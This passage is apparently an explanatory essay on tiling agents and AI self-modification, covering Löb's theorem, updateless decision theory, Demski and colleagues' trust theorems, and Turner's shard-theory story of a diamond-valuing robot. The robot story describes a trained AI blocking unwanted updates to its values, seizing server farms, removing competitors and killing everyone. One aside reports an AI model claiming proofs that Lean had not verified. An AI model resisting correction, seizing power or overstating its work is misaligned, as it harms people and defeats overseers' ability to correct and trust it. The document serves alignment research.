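If the agent keeps one theory, T, but relaxes its rule for acting, its check may no longer rule out any action. Suppose an action is acceptable if it fills the order or if T proves that it is acceptable. The parent can then approve its successor, because a proof that an action is acceptable makes it acceptable by definition. But for the same reason, T proves "if T proves this action acceptable, it is acceptable" for every action, including melting down the wire cutter. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable.

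Another idea is to run the chain upwards, so that T0 has axioms stating that T1's proofs are correct, T1 has the same axioms about T2, and so on without end. No theory refers directly to its own proofs. But T1 is just T0 with every index raised by one, so T0 can show that anything it proves has a matching proof in T1. Since T0 also has axioms about T1's reliability, it can prove its own reliability, and from that it can prove every statement.

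Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this by attaching a condition to each set of axioms. Theory *n* accepts the proofs of the next theory only if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a version of set theory much stronger than arithmetic. If ZF is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, every number meets this condition, and T0 can verify this for any particular number by calculation. But T0 can't prove that all numbers meet it, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. T0 therefore can't carry out the argument about raising the numbers, which requires the general statement.

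With this repair, a parent can approve successors indefinitely without their theories falling below a fixed strength, but it also comes to believe that ZF is inconsistent. T0 proves that if all numbers passed, T0 itself would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that some number fails, which means that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that starts with this false belief might still make paperclips successfully, but few designers would want it to reason about anything that depends on set theory.

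Their other workaround, parametric polymorphism, lets the parent and successor use exactly the same theory. It adds a symbol *k* that stands for an unspecified whole number. Under the new axioms, if *k* is greater than 0 and the theory proves X, then X is true with *k* replaced by *k* − 1. When a successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps.

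These axioms are consistent whatever number *k* stands for. When *k* is 0, they are true because they require nothing. Suppose they are true when *k* is 5. Then everything the theory proves is also true when *k* is 5. When *k* is 6, the axioms require only that the theorems be true after *k* is lowered to 5, so they are true for 6 as well. The same argument extends to 7 and every larger number. People outside the theory can therefore take *k* to be as large as they like. The agent, however, has to act on beliefs about a number whose value it doesn't know, and it isn't clear what these beliefs would mean to it. Its assurances also last for only *k* steps, not forever.

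A third way around the problem is to limit the kind of sentence for which agents trust one another's proofs. In a separate 2013 report, Fallenstein built an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true sentences. Each theory proves that if the next one proves a sentence of the form "every number has property *P*", then that sentence is true, provided that a computer can check *P* for any one number. "For all *t*, the AI does not destroy the world before time *t*" has this form if a computer could simulate the world.

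Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of discounted utility can take this form too. A plan is at least as good as the default over an infinite future if, for any two times, the plan's utility up to the first plus the most it could still gain afterward is at least the default's utility up to the second. Each check is finite if the utilities and discount factors are computable, so agents can trust one another's proofs about discounted utility through an unlimited series of rewrites. This is probably the most useful of the escapes, but it doesn't cover every goal. "The agent will eventually press the button" does not have the required form, because no finite period of waiting would show that it was false.

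### Logics in which agents don't know what they know

Löb's argument applies to any reasoner that satisfies the three facts about T and can form the self-referring sentence. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies it to the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. These two axioms imply that an agent that knows X also knows that it knows X (positive introspection), which corresponds to the third fact about T. If the agent can also consider sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's argument shows that it knows every sentence, true or false. The standard logic of belief, KD45, fails for a similar reason.

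Ahrenbach proposes two logics that give up positive introspection, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, and believe something without believing that it believes it. To partly compensate, each logic adds a condition on belief. In the first, an agent believes X only if its other beliefs are consistent with its knowing X. The second has a weaker condition, that what the agent knows must be consistent with its knowing X. Both keep the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Ahrenbach considered dropping that axiom instead, but thought this would go against the whole history of Western philosophy. Losing introspection seems less serious in a model of people, who are often unsure whether they know something.

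Both logics block Löb's argument, but a shorter argument, which uses no introspection, still leads to a contradiction. Let S be the sentence "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true, and so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know S. This statement is S itself, so the logic has proved S. Both logics include the rule that an agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent also knows S. The logics may work well for ordinary sentences, but they are inconsistent for an agent that can reason about S, and Ahrenbach insists that a human-like agent can reason about such sentences.

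The proposal also seems hard to apply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent. That agent treats having a proof as knowledge, and any theory with enough arithmetic proves □A → □□A. The designers can't remove this property without making the theory too weak to check proofs. Ahrenbach's logics also don't model successors, so they don't show whether an agent that used them would approve of another like itself.

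### What a successful proof would guarantee

Suppose someone found a solution without any of these drawbacks. If T's axioms, including its description of the world, were true, a parent could then approve a successor with the same goal and way of reasoning, and be sure that the successor's actions would meet the goal as written. The designers write that goal by hand, and the successor shares it by assumption. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, this assumption is in the first condition, which connects the parent's expected utility to the successor's.

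The theorem would be about whether the parent can rely on the successor's reasoning. It would not show that the goal was good or that the agent approves only of successors like itself. The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes agents that will approve the construction of highly similar agents, which in Yudkowsky's terms is reflective consistency, a weaker property than stability. The paperclip machine might also approve a staple machine if it could prove that the staple machine would fill the paperclip order first. Its rule protects the order, and protects the successor's goal only if filling the order depends on that goal.

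Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property can't generally be expected to tile on its own, because the argument for it relies on other properties of the agent, which must tile as well. In the two-program design, for example, a successor with a faulty verifier could have the right goal and still act on invalid proofs. Whether the proof works also depends on the environment. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that it works in one kind of environment, a network of causes and effects with a specific structure. An agent there can prove what it needs to know about its surroundings, but engineers would still have to show that a real environment was similar enough.

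### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Sceptics have reason to doubt that the obstacle will affect real systems. An agent that tests its successor, or just estimates how well it will do, never needs T to prove □X → X. The agent takes some risk with each rewrite, but engineers routinely accept risks of this kind.

Some readers of this research would also prefer to fix the part of the system that decides which changes to accept. The AI could still learn new facts and methods and become very capable. Its designers would have to trust the fixed part, but the AI would not have to prove that a new version was trustworthy, which might make useful guarantees easier to obtain. This approach would not cover an AI that redesigned itself completely or found a way to build a separate machine without the fixed part.

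Fallenstein and Soares defend the work on two grounds. First, formal logic suits questions about source code, though it may be a poor tool for predicting the weather. An AI that wanted very high confidence in some property of its next version would probably use formal logic. Second, they expect such an AI to change itself often in small ways while leaving most of its design alone. If it had to adopt a weaker theory each time, even a minor repair would reduce what it could prove.

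Their other reason is that similar problems may appear in systems that don't rely on proofs. The argument for leaving the button to a later self depends only on trust in that self's reasoning, and the probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues shows that giving up proof doesn't necessarily remove the problem. This is good evidence that "it reasons as I do, so I can trust it" is an unsafe rule to build into an agent, but weaker evidence about trained systems, because the probabilistic system was also mathematical logic, with its rules for trusting itself written in advance.

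## An expected-utility agent offered a change to its own policy

A proof-based agent gets stuck because it can't prove that its successor's proofs are sound. An agent that weighs probabilities acts on its best estimate, so it may never need such a proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in a 2013 LessWrong post that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport attempted to show this in *Understanding Trust* (March 2025). Their three main theorems concern agents that maximize expected utility, and they call the results mathematical sketches.

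### What the agent can change

Demski and colleagues define trust between agent-moments, where an agent-moment is an agent at the time of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The paperclip machine on Monday trusts itself on Tuesday if it expects no gain from changing what it will do on Tuesday. Trust is relative to a list of possible changes, and an agent that is indifferent to a change still trusts.

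The agent offered the change and the agent whose decisions it would affect can be different. A person trusts an AI system in this sense if she would not change its decisions even when she could, and alignment researchers hope to make such trust justified. Likewise, an AI that trusts people has no reason to interfere when they switch it off.

In this model, an agent modifies itself by changing its policy. A policy is like a table that lists one response for every observation the agent might make, where an observation includes the agent's memories. Each line of the table, an observation paired with a response, is called a policy-point. A self-modifying action fixes the responses on certain lines, whatever the agent would otherwise have chosen.

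Every self-modifying action has a double, an action that looks the same to an onlooker but doesn't modify the agent. If a robot could take a soldering iron to its own circuits, the double is to pretend to do so. A policy's effective policy is the result of replacing each self-modifying action with its double, writing the responses it would have forced directly into the table, and repeating until no self-modification is left. If the paperclip machine's policy is to install a patch on Monday that forces it to make staples on Tuesday, its effective policy is to pretend to install the patch on Monday and still make staples on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues exclude problems in which the replacements would go on forever or the result would depend on their order.

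The agent scores every policy with the same utility function, which is not part of the table. A patch that changes the agent's goal from making paperclips to making staples therefore appears in the table only as the responses a staple maker would give. The theorems assume a fixed goal and are about whether the agent keeps its way of choosing.

### Why causal decision theory does not tile

An agent with a settled goal may still want to change how it pursues that goal. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that is never wrong puts $1,000 in a glass box. It also puts $1,000,000 in a closed box, but only if it has predicted that the agent will take only the closed box. The agent then takes either the closed box or both boxes.

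A causal decision theorist considers only the effects of its choice, and its choice can't change whether the closed box is full or empty. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor foresaw this and left the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

Suppose a programmer offers the agent a patch the day before the prediction. The patch forces the agent to take only the closed box. Installing it would cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box, so by the agent's own causal standard, installing the patch is worth $1,000,000 and refusing it is worth $1,000. The agent installs it and no longer follows causal decision theory when choosing between the boxes. If the offer came the day after the prediction, the agent would refuse, because the patch could no longer affect the closed box's contents and would only cost the agent the $1,000 in the glass box.

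The predictor responds only to which boxes an agent will take. It would pay any agent that takes only the closed box, however the agent reached that choice, so the problem isn't rigged against causal decision theorists as such.

### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the response to its present observation that is best according to its prior beliefs. Informally, it does what it would have wanted to commit itself to if it had considered in advance that it might end up in this situation. In Newcomb's problem it takes only the closed box, so it doesn't need the patch.

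In another problem, counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100 if it would have handed over the $10 on heads. An agent that has seen heads and updated its beliefs sees only a loss of $10, so it refuses. A UDT agent still weighs both outcomes of the flip. Its expected gain from a policy of paying is half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45, and its expected gain from refusing is zero, so it pays. Before the flip, the agent that later refuses would have paid up to $45 for a patch that made it hand over the $10. This counts against both causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the outcome looks given that the agent takes it.

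Handing over $10 after seeing heads can look absurd. Some philosophers see no real conflict between UDT and its rivals, because UDT identifies the best policy to have and its rivals identify the best action to take now. Demski replies that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice would not set those decisions against one another. He concedes that UDT requires a prior, while its rivals require only the agent's present beliefs, and that it isn't obvious what a real agent's prior is.

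Dai's two versions of the theory differ in how much the agent chooses at once. Let the agent's expected utility, calculated from its prior, be *V*(*o* → *a*) if it responds to observation *o* with action *a*, and *V*(π) if it follows the whole policy π.

- UDT 1.0: on seeing *o*, take the action *a* with the highest *V*(*o* → *a*).
- UDT 1.1: follow the policy π with the highest *V*(π).

Dai introduced UDT 1.1 because a UDT 1.0 agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues give an example in which an agent presses either a red button or a green one. An experimenter then erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to press again. The agent remembers the payouts, which are $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise.

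Suppose the agent's prior gives a 20% chance that its other press is green, whichever button it presses now. Green is then worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so a UDT 1.0 agent presses red. It reasons the same way at the other press and ends up with $5. It would press green if it put the chance above one in three. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four possible pairs of presses and picks green twice. If the two occasions looked identical to the agent, UDT 1.0 would also pick green, because one choice would determine both presses.

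This example becomes a test of tiling if the experimenter adds a third option at the first press, to press green and rewire oneself to press green again next time. Demski and colleagues don't take the example this far. The new option is worth $10, so the UDT 1.0 agent strictly prefers it to pressing either button unmodified. For an agent that is 90% confident that it will press green again, green alone is worth $9. This agent would press green both times without the modification, but it would still pay up to a dollar for it.

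### Fairness and coordination

An environment could punish agents for staying as they are, so any tiling theorem has to assume that the world is fair. In Demski and colleagues' sense, it is fair to punish agents for walking east, because they could walk another way, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++ instead of Python. Their Policy Fairness assumption is that policies with the same effective policy have the same value. In symbols, if eff(π) = eff(ρ), then *V*(π) = *V*(ρ).

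Everitt and colleagues use modification independence for the same purpose. With it, they note, designers do not need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function. Such a penalty would be hard to write if the designers wanted to allow only some modifications. Holtman's Bribal Cat violates Policy Fairness because it rewards the modification itself.

Under Policy Fairness, a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification (Theorem 1). For any such policy, the agent could instead choose its effective policy, which contains no self-modification. Policy Fairness implies that the two are worth the same, so the self-modifying policy can't beat every alternative.

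Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. A UDT 1.1 agent settles all its responses in one enormous calculation, so it never has to rely on a later decision it has not already made. The Vingean principle therefore has no role, and no powerful agent could feasibly work that way.

A UDT 1.0 agent makes its decisions one at a time, without knowing how it will make the others. By Theorem 2, it never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given Policy Fairness and a further assumption called Policy Coordination. Let π₀ be the policy the agent follows. Policy Coordination requires that if another policy π is at least as good as π₀ overall, each of π's responses also looks at least as good as π₀'s when the agent considers that response alone. In symbols, if *V*(π) ≥ *V*(π₀), then *V*(*o* → π(*o*)) ≥ *V*(*o* → π₀(*o*)) for every observation *o*.

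The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action at some observation, so π₀ contains this action. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy of π₀ is as good overall as π₀. The effective policy responds to that observation with the harmless double, and by Policy Coordination the double looks at least as good as the self-modifying action. The agent therefore can't strictly prefer the self-modifying action.

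The two-button agent violates Policy Coordination. Pressing green twice is worth $10 and pressing red twice is worth $5, but when a press is considered alone, green is worth $2 and red $4. Theorem 2 excludes such failures by assumption, without showing that they are rare or that an agent would learn to avoid them. Demski and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They wanted the agent's trust in its decisions to come from the way it makes them.

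### An agent that reasons about its own rule

In Theorem 3, a UDT 1.0 agent infers from what it knows about its own decision rule that its later choice is trustworthy. Let *m* be a self-modifying action the agent could take at observation *o*, and let *h* be the harmless double of *m*. *V*(*x*) is the expected utility, under the prior, of responding to *o* with *x*. *V*(*x*, *y*) is the expected utility of responding to *o* with *x* and to another observation, *o′*, with *y*.

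The agent may be unsure what it will do at *o′*, but it can still reason about descriptions of its choice. Let *J* be "the *o′* half of the best pair of responses, whatever that is", and let *D* be "whatever UDT 1.0 recommends at *o′*". The theorem has five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: *m* forces exactly one response, *f*, at a different observation *o′*, and *f* is not itself a self-modification.
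- Fine-Grained Fairness: taking *m* is worth the same as taking *h* and responding to *o′* with *f* anyway.
- Faith in Joint Argmax: the agent expects at least as much from the best action at *o* combined with *J* as from the best pair itself.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that *D* and *J* are the same response.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it will do *D* at *o′*, though it need not know which action that is.

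The proof shows that *m* is worth no more than the best action at *o* that leaves the agent unmodified. Each line of the proof in the table below follows from the one above it. *x* ranges over actions at *o* that are not self-modifications, and *y* ranges over all actions at *o′*.

The last two columns apply the chain to the two-button problem, where *o* is the first press and *o′* is the second. The harmful patch presses green now and forces red next time, and the agent considering it is certain that it would press green next time without the patch. The helpful patch presses green now and forces green next time, but the agent considering it has the 20% prior.

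| Line of the proof | Reason | Harmful patch | Helpful patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *V*(*m*) | | $0 | $10 |
| = *V*(*h*, *f*) | Fine-Grained Fairness | $0 | $10 |
| ≤ max *V*(*x*, *f*) | *h* is one of the actions *x* | $5 | $10 |
| ≤ max *V*(*x*, *y*) | *f* is one of the actions *y* | $10 | $10 |
| ≤ max *V*(*x*, *J*) | Faith in Joint Argmax | $10 | $10 |
| = max *V*(*x*, *D*) | Action Coordination | $10 | $4 (the step fails) |
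| = max *V*(*x*) | Knowledge of Decision Procedure | $10 | $4 |

The chain holds for the harmful patch. The agent can get $10 by pressing green and leaving itself unchanged, so it has no reason to accept a patch worth nothing. For the helpful patch, the chain fails at Action Coordination. The agent can see from the payouts that *J* is green, and it knows it will follow UDT 1.0 at the second press, but it thinks there is an 80% chance that the rule will then recommend red. Any doubt would bring the last two lines below $10. In this problem, the assumptions hold only for an agent that is certain it will coordinate with itself.

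Theorem 3 still improves on the other two because the agent doesn't have to predict what it would do without the patch. It knows what the patch would force it to do, but for the unpatched case it only needs to know that its choice will follow UDT 1.0. Demski and colleagues therefore count the result as satisfying the Vingean principle.

They also admit that Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to breaking that principle, because the agent must know how much its later choice is worth before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. An agent that overestimates its later choice may also satisfy the assumption, because all the expectations are its own. It could therefore leave its policy unchanged just as an accurate agent would, and we can't tell from the theorem which of them is right to do so.

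### Ties, large changes and accidents

All three theorems rule out a strict preference for self-modification, but not indifference. An agent that rates two options equally may take either, so it could accept a patch that changes its response to something it expects never to see. If it did see that thing, the new response could be bad. In Yudkowsky's terms, the results are closer to reflective consistency than to stability, because they show only that keeping the current policy is among the agent's best options.

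Designers could add a rule for ties. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard lets an agent modify itself only for a strict gain, since a change that brings no improvement isn't worth the effort. He proves that under this rule the agent will not modify itself. The agent would also keep the rule itself, because removing it would normally bring no gain. But the rule depends on exact comparisons, and an agent whose estimates contain small errors will sometimes see a gain where there is only a tie.

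The staple patch would change what the paperclip machine does in almost every situation, so it falls outside Theorem 3, which allows each modification to force only one policy-point. The other two theorems can still apply to it. Demski and colleagues think this restriction could be relaxed considerably. They expect some limit to remain for agents that learn from experience, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time.

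Their model also treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions that always work as intended, but real agents can damage themselves by accident. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. He calls the paper an incremental improvement. According to his *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), it began when Scott Garrabrant suggested strengthening the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. In the two-button problem, for instance, a reliable message that the first press was green would make pressing green second worth $10 and pressing red worth nothing.

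### Agents with limited time to think

Theorem 3 requires the agent to have accurate expectations about its own expectations without working out the choices those expectations are about. The probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues can handle this kind of self-reference without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

Demski and colleagues prefer to start from logical induction, Garrabrant and others' theory of how to reason with limited computing power. A logical inductor treats its probabilities as prices in a market and adjusts them so that no trader with limited computing power can exploit them indefinitely. *Logical Induction* (2016) includes theorems about self-trust. If an inductor knows what probabilities its future self will assign to a sequence of sentences, it learns to assign the same probabilities promptly. These theorems cover trust in later beliefs, but tiling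 also requires an agent to trust its later decisions.

UDT suits a logical inductor badly. It would have the inductor keep acting on its earliest beliefs, which can be almost anything because it has not yet had time to think. Demski and colleagues want an agent that acts as if it had updated whenever doing so is to its advantage. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows the agent some trial flips.

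In one variant, Omega decides whether to pay by asking what the agent would do after seeing these same trial flips. The agent should use the flips to estimate the coin's bias, and hand over the $10 if the probability of heads is below 10/11, the point at which the expected loss on heads equals the expected gain on tails. In the other variant, Omega averages over all the trial flips the agent might have seen. The flips then make no difference, so the agent should pay as if the coin were fair. UDT 1.1 gives the right answer in both variants, because it uses the trial flips exactly when Omega does.

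Nobody yet knows how to make a UDT agent built on a logical inductor behave this way. It isn't clear what such an agent observes. Its beliefs change as it thinks for longer, even without new input, so Demski and colleagues propose to treat its complete list of beliefs as the observation. But a sentence stating the whole list is far too long for the inductor to have given it a probability. Sam Eisenstat's modified inductor deals with the length, but other problems remain. Demski and Martín Soto had already specified a version of UDT for inductors, but it led to no tiling theorem, and Demski and colleagues don't consider it a very good one.

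*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unreviewed page on a personal website with no author or date, claims to go further. It weakens Faith in Joint Argmax by letting the agent undervalue its later choice by up to ε. The proof uses that assumption only once and the later steps are exact, so a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. This part is easy to check and seems correct.

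The rest of the page argues that learning shrinks the error. If an agent repeatedly faces the same pair of choices and keeps testing every combination, its average error per round would tend to zero. It could test combinations with the harmless double, so testing would not require any permanent change.

Even if the proofs are right, a low average error gives weak protection against a permanent change. An agent that overrates a self-modification by a dollar at rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes this mistake a thousand times in the first million rounds. Its average error is then a tenth of a cent and still falling, but it might have changed itself permanently in any of those thousand rounds. The page also has results for agents that don't test every combination. These results require the agent's response at *o* to be best whatever it does at *o′*. They therefore don't cover the two-button problem,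 where pressing green is best only if the other press is green too.

### One reasoner trusting another

Demski has since given decision theory a lower priority. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to an AI safety mentoring programme, he says he wants to model something closer to what happens at the leading AI laboratories. In his model, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents progress in AI, and Demski asks when one inductor should trust another. An apparently earlier MATS version of the page starts with an agent that trusts itself, and applicants were expected to know UDT more than logical induction.

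*What Comes with Cheap Math*, which Demski posted in mid-2026, describes his two months of work with Anson Berns on the new question. They took an existing account of when one person should defer to another's judgement and translated it into a criterion for trust between inductors. Demski looked mainly for designs that meet the criterion, while Berns concentrated on negative results. They did most of the mathematics by chatting with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, and had it write proofs for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs or even their theorem statements. He had already found several large gaps between the AI's claims and what Lean had verified, and he expected to find more. So it is too early to rely on these results.

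Demski also lists ways the model would fall short even if the theorems hold up. It ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. It addresses only outer alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goal to learn, and leaves out whether the AI would actually learn it. It also ignores updatelessness and takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. By the standard of the 2025 paper, an agent that takes both boxes has reason to rewrite itself. Demski has thus set aside, for now, the property that made UDT attractive in order to study two different reasoners that learn with limited computing power.

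## A robot trained to value diamonds

Demski and colleagues give their agents a fixed utility function and ask whether the agents would keep their way of choosing. A trained agent first has to acquire something like a goal. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner gives shard theory's most detailed account of how an agent might acquire one and then keep it. The account is a story about a hypothetical robot. Turner wrote that he was making up details, and that many would turn out to be wrong even if the broad story held. He also thought language models were a more likely route to advanced AI than the reinforcement learning in his story, but he found reinforcement learning easier to think about.

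Turner wanted to know whether ordinary rewards could produce an AI that cares about diamonds while it is stupid and still cares about them once it is smart. He chose diamonds to avoid having to say what people value. The robot in his story kills everyone in the process of making diamonds, but the outcome still counts as a success because the designers want only a machine that makes many diamonds.

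### How the diamond-shard forms

The robot starts with a large network trained to predict many kinds of data, including more data about diamonds than usual, so it has a concept of a diamond. It has also learned to move by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk over to diamonds because they want them. The designers then switch to reinforcement learning and reward the robot for going near real diamonds. They never reset it between tasks, so it can carry memories from one to the next.

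In the first scenes, a diamond is in plain view. Sometimes the robot walks up to it and gets a reward, and sometimes it wanders off. The training algorithm compares a batch of these attempts and adjusts the network to make the rewarded actions more likely. Since the network already represents diamonds, one of the easiest adjustments is to link its concept of a diamond to the movements it has learned. This creates the first diamond-shard, which is roughly "if there is a diamond nearby, approach it".

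The same scenes could also produce a shard for shiny things, or for objects in general. The designers therefore replace the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object, and penalize the robot for approaching the replacement. The concept of a diamond then separates the rewarded scenes from the penalized ones better than any other simple concept the robot has. Turner imagines between 50 and 1,000 such trials. At this stage the robot knows nothing about its training, so it can't be approaching diamonds just to protect some other value from change.

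John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the labels were the story's main flaw, because people make mistakes when they hand out rewards. If they sometimes reward the robot for approaching a convincing fake, a shard for things that look like diamonds will fit the rewards better than a shard for diamonds, and training will strengthen it more. He recalled an AI that learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

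Turner replied that the robot might well acquire both shards. Later tasks, such as text adventures in which the robot hunts for diamonds, would do little to strengthen a shard for things that merely look right. His argument requires the diamond-shard to be powerful, but not to be the only one. The gripper is good evidence that a trained system can learn a systematic error made by human judges, but not evidence about whether that error would displace the intended value or exist alongside it.

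### Making the robot smarter

The designers now set harder tasks, such as chess games and real mazes, and put a diamond at the end of each. When the robot solves a maze, training strengthens whatever helped, which may include a new maze-solving shard as well as the diamond-shard. A maze-solving shard is strengthened mainly by mazes, but every rewarded event involves a diamond, so the diamond-shard grows the most. It gradually becomes active in most situations.

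The designers also offer the robot gambles, such as a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. They penalize the safe choice and reward the gamble, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average. This pushes the robot towards caring about the expected number of diamonds, at least in choices that resemble the ones in training.

As the robot learns more about the world, it may develop concepts that are more useful than "diamond" but alien to people. Turner expects the old concept to survive because decisions based on it keep earning rewards. One commenter worried that the robot's own wish to keep its current concept might be the only thing preventing a drift towards alien ones. Turner, replying as TurnTrout, agreed that this was possible. If so, the robot could lose the concept before becoming able to protect it.

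The whole story assumes that what a network learns early shapes what it learns later. Another commenter suspected that this effect shrinks as networks grow, because each update changes a very large network only slightly and may strengthen every relevant part at once. They also thought it too good to be true that the quirks of training should be exactly what alignment needs. Turner answered that being too good to be true doesn't cause a plan to fail. He is right, but his answer gives no reason to expect the effect in large networks.

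### The robot learns to predict itself

The robot is still training to predict what it will observe next, and its observations now depend on its own decisions. If it decides to open a door, it will see what is on the other side. To predict well, it has to learn which situations activate which of its shards.

Turner gives the example of someone who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby. Suppose this person imagines leaving the house by a route that passes a bag. If he doesn't realise that seeing the bag will activate his pretzel-shard, he will wrongly predict that he leaves without eating. A robot that makes the same kind of mistake will get many of its long-range predictions wrong, so training gives it a better model of itself.

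In the same way, the robot learns that rewards change it. At first it may notice only that its decisions shift after certain events. Later it understands the training algorithm well enough to predict roughly how an experience will alter its shards. Knowing itself better helps with almost any goal, so most of its shards favour plans such as reading about machine learning or recording its own internal activity.

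In Turner's argument against value drift, the robot considers a year of work that would repeatedly reward it for gaining power. It predicts that this would strengthen its power-seeking shard so much that it would later make 100 diamonds instead of 1,000 (the figures are illustrative). The diamond-shard makes the robot less likely to choose plans that lead to fewer diamonds, so the robot turns down the work. Like the paperclip machine, it needs no separate desire to keep its values.

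Turner lists three ways the robot could still stop caring about diamonds. Further training could weaken the diamond-shard. A new environment could activate a different mix of shards, so that the robot pursued diamonds in training but power after deployment. Finally, some shards could suddenly cause the robot to rewrite itself in their favour, which Turner calls an "internal coup". The robot's defences include restoring an earlier copy of itself when it detects drift, limiting how strongly each shard can influence it, and blocking unwanted updates.

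Turner thinks the robot could align its successors more easily than human designers can align an AI. It can read and edit its own network, and its successors are modified versions of itself rather than unfamiliar designs. It can also test an update on an isolated copy, study the result, and skip any update it can't understand. These tests avoid the Löbian obstacle, but they provide evidence only about the situations the robot tries and the parts of the copy it understands.

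### The values handshake

The LessWrong reference page *Values handshakes* traces the term to an essay by Scott Alexander. He imagined an AI from Earth that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meeting one from the Andromeda galaxy that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. If they fought, either could be destroyed, both would use resources for weapons instead of paperclips or thumbtacks, and even the winner might end up weaker. A values handshake is a trade they make to avoid war. Turner applies the idea to the shards inside a single robot.

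By this point in the story, the robot has taken over the world's server farms and removed its competitors, so it can take its time improving itself. It has the following shards.

| Shard | What it steers the robot towards | When it is active |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Acquiring diamonds | Most situations |
| | Being near diamonds | When it can easily bring diamonds close |
| | Seeing diamonds | When diamonds are nearby |
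| | Producing diamonds | When materials and technology are nearby |
| Power-seeking | More options and better odds of survival | Most situations |
| Reward | A high value where the system used to record reward | Where reward used to be easy to get |
| Games | Playing and winning | Near a video game, or during one |
| Human approval (weak) | Approval | Near people, in the original training setting |

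These shards can interfere with one another. Turner imagines that the robot is close to some diamonds when it gets a brief chance to acquire 100 more somewhere else. The seeing-diamonds part of its diamond-shard activates, so the robot goes to look at the nearby diamonds and misses the chance.

Suppose the robot spends an hour looking at the nearby diamonds. If it had secured the distant diamonds first, it could still have spent an hour looking at the nearby ones afterwards, and would have had 100 more to look at. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement because it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. By the standard of each shard involved, the robot does at least as well if it rewrites itself to secure the distant diamonds before looking at the nearby ones.

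Turner expects the robot to remove conflicts like this until its shards have become a "reflectively stable, globally activated utility function". This function would count diamonds acquired, time spent near diamonds and looking at them, gains in power, and games won. The parts of the diamond-shard that pursued diamonds most aggressively earned the most reward in training, so they have the most influence on the result. The robot then makes an enormous number of diamonds.

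The example works because only one of the two opportunities is about to disappear. If the nearby diamonds were about to vanish as well, the robot could have either the hour of looking or the 100 diamonds, but not both, and it would need an exchange rate between them. If an hour of looking is worth 50 diamonds, it should fetch, and if an hour is worth 200, it should look. Either rate gives a coherent policy, and the Pareto argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other. So we have a reason to expect the robot to become more coherent, but we can't yet work out which utility function it will adopt.

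Turner's best guess is that each shard influences the final values roughly in proportion to its strength, once it passes some threshold of approval from the other shards. He thinks his own urge to avoid spiders might not noticeably affect the values he would settle on. He also expects shards to block any utility function with foreseeably absurd results. If an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds could foresee that a utility function would fill the universe with tiny patterns that technically count as dogs and diamonds, it would reject that function.

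### Three ways the robot could lose its goal

Turner does not discuss the three conditions under which a realistic agent keeps its utility function. His robot has no utility function before the handshake, so each condition needs a counterpart for shards.

A realistic agent judges a change by its current utility function, but the robot takes diamonds into account only if its diamond-shard is active when it decides. Suppose the robot is absorbed in a video game when it must accept or refuse an update that would improve its play and weaken its interest in diamonds. If only the games shard is active, nothing weighs against accepting. Turner answers that varied training makes the diamond-shard active in almost every situation. But deciding whether to rewrite oneself is not much like a training task such as walking to the end of a maze, so the shard may not be active for that decision.

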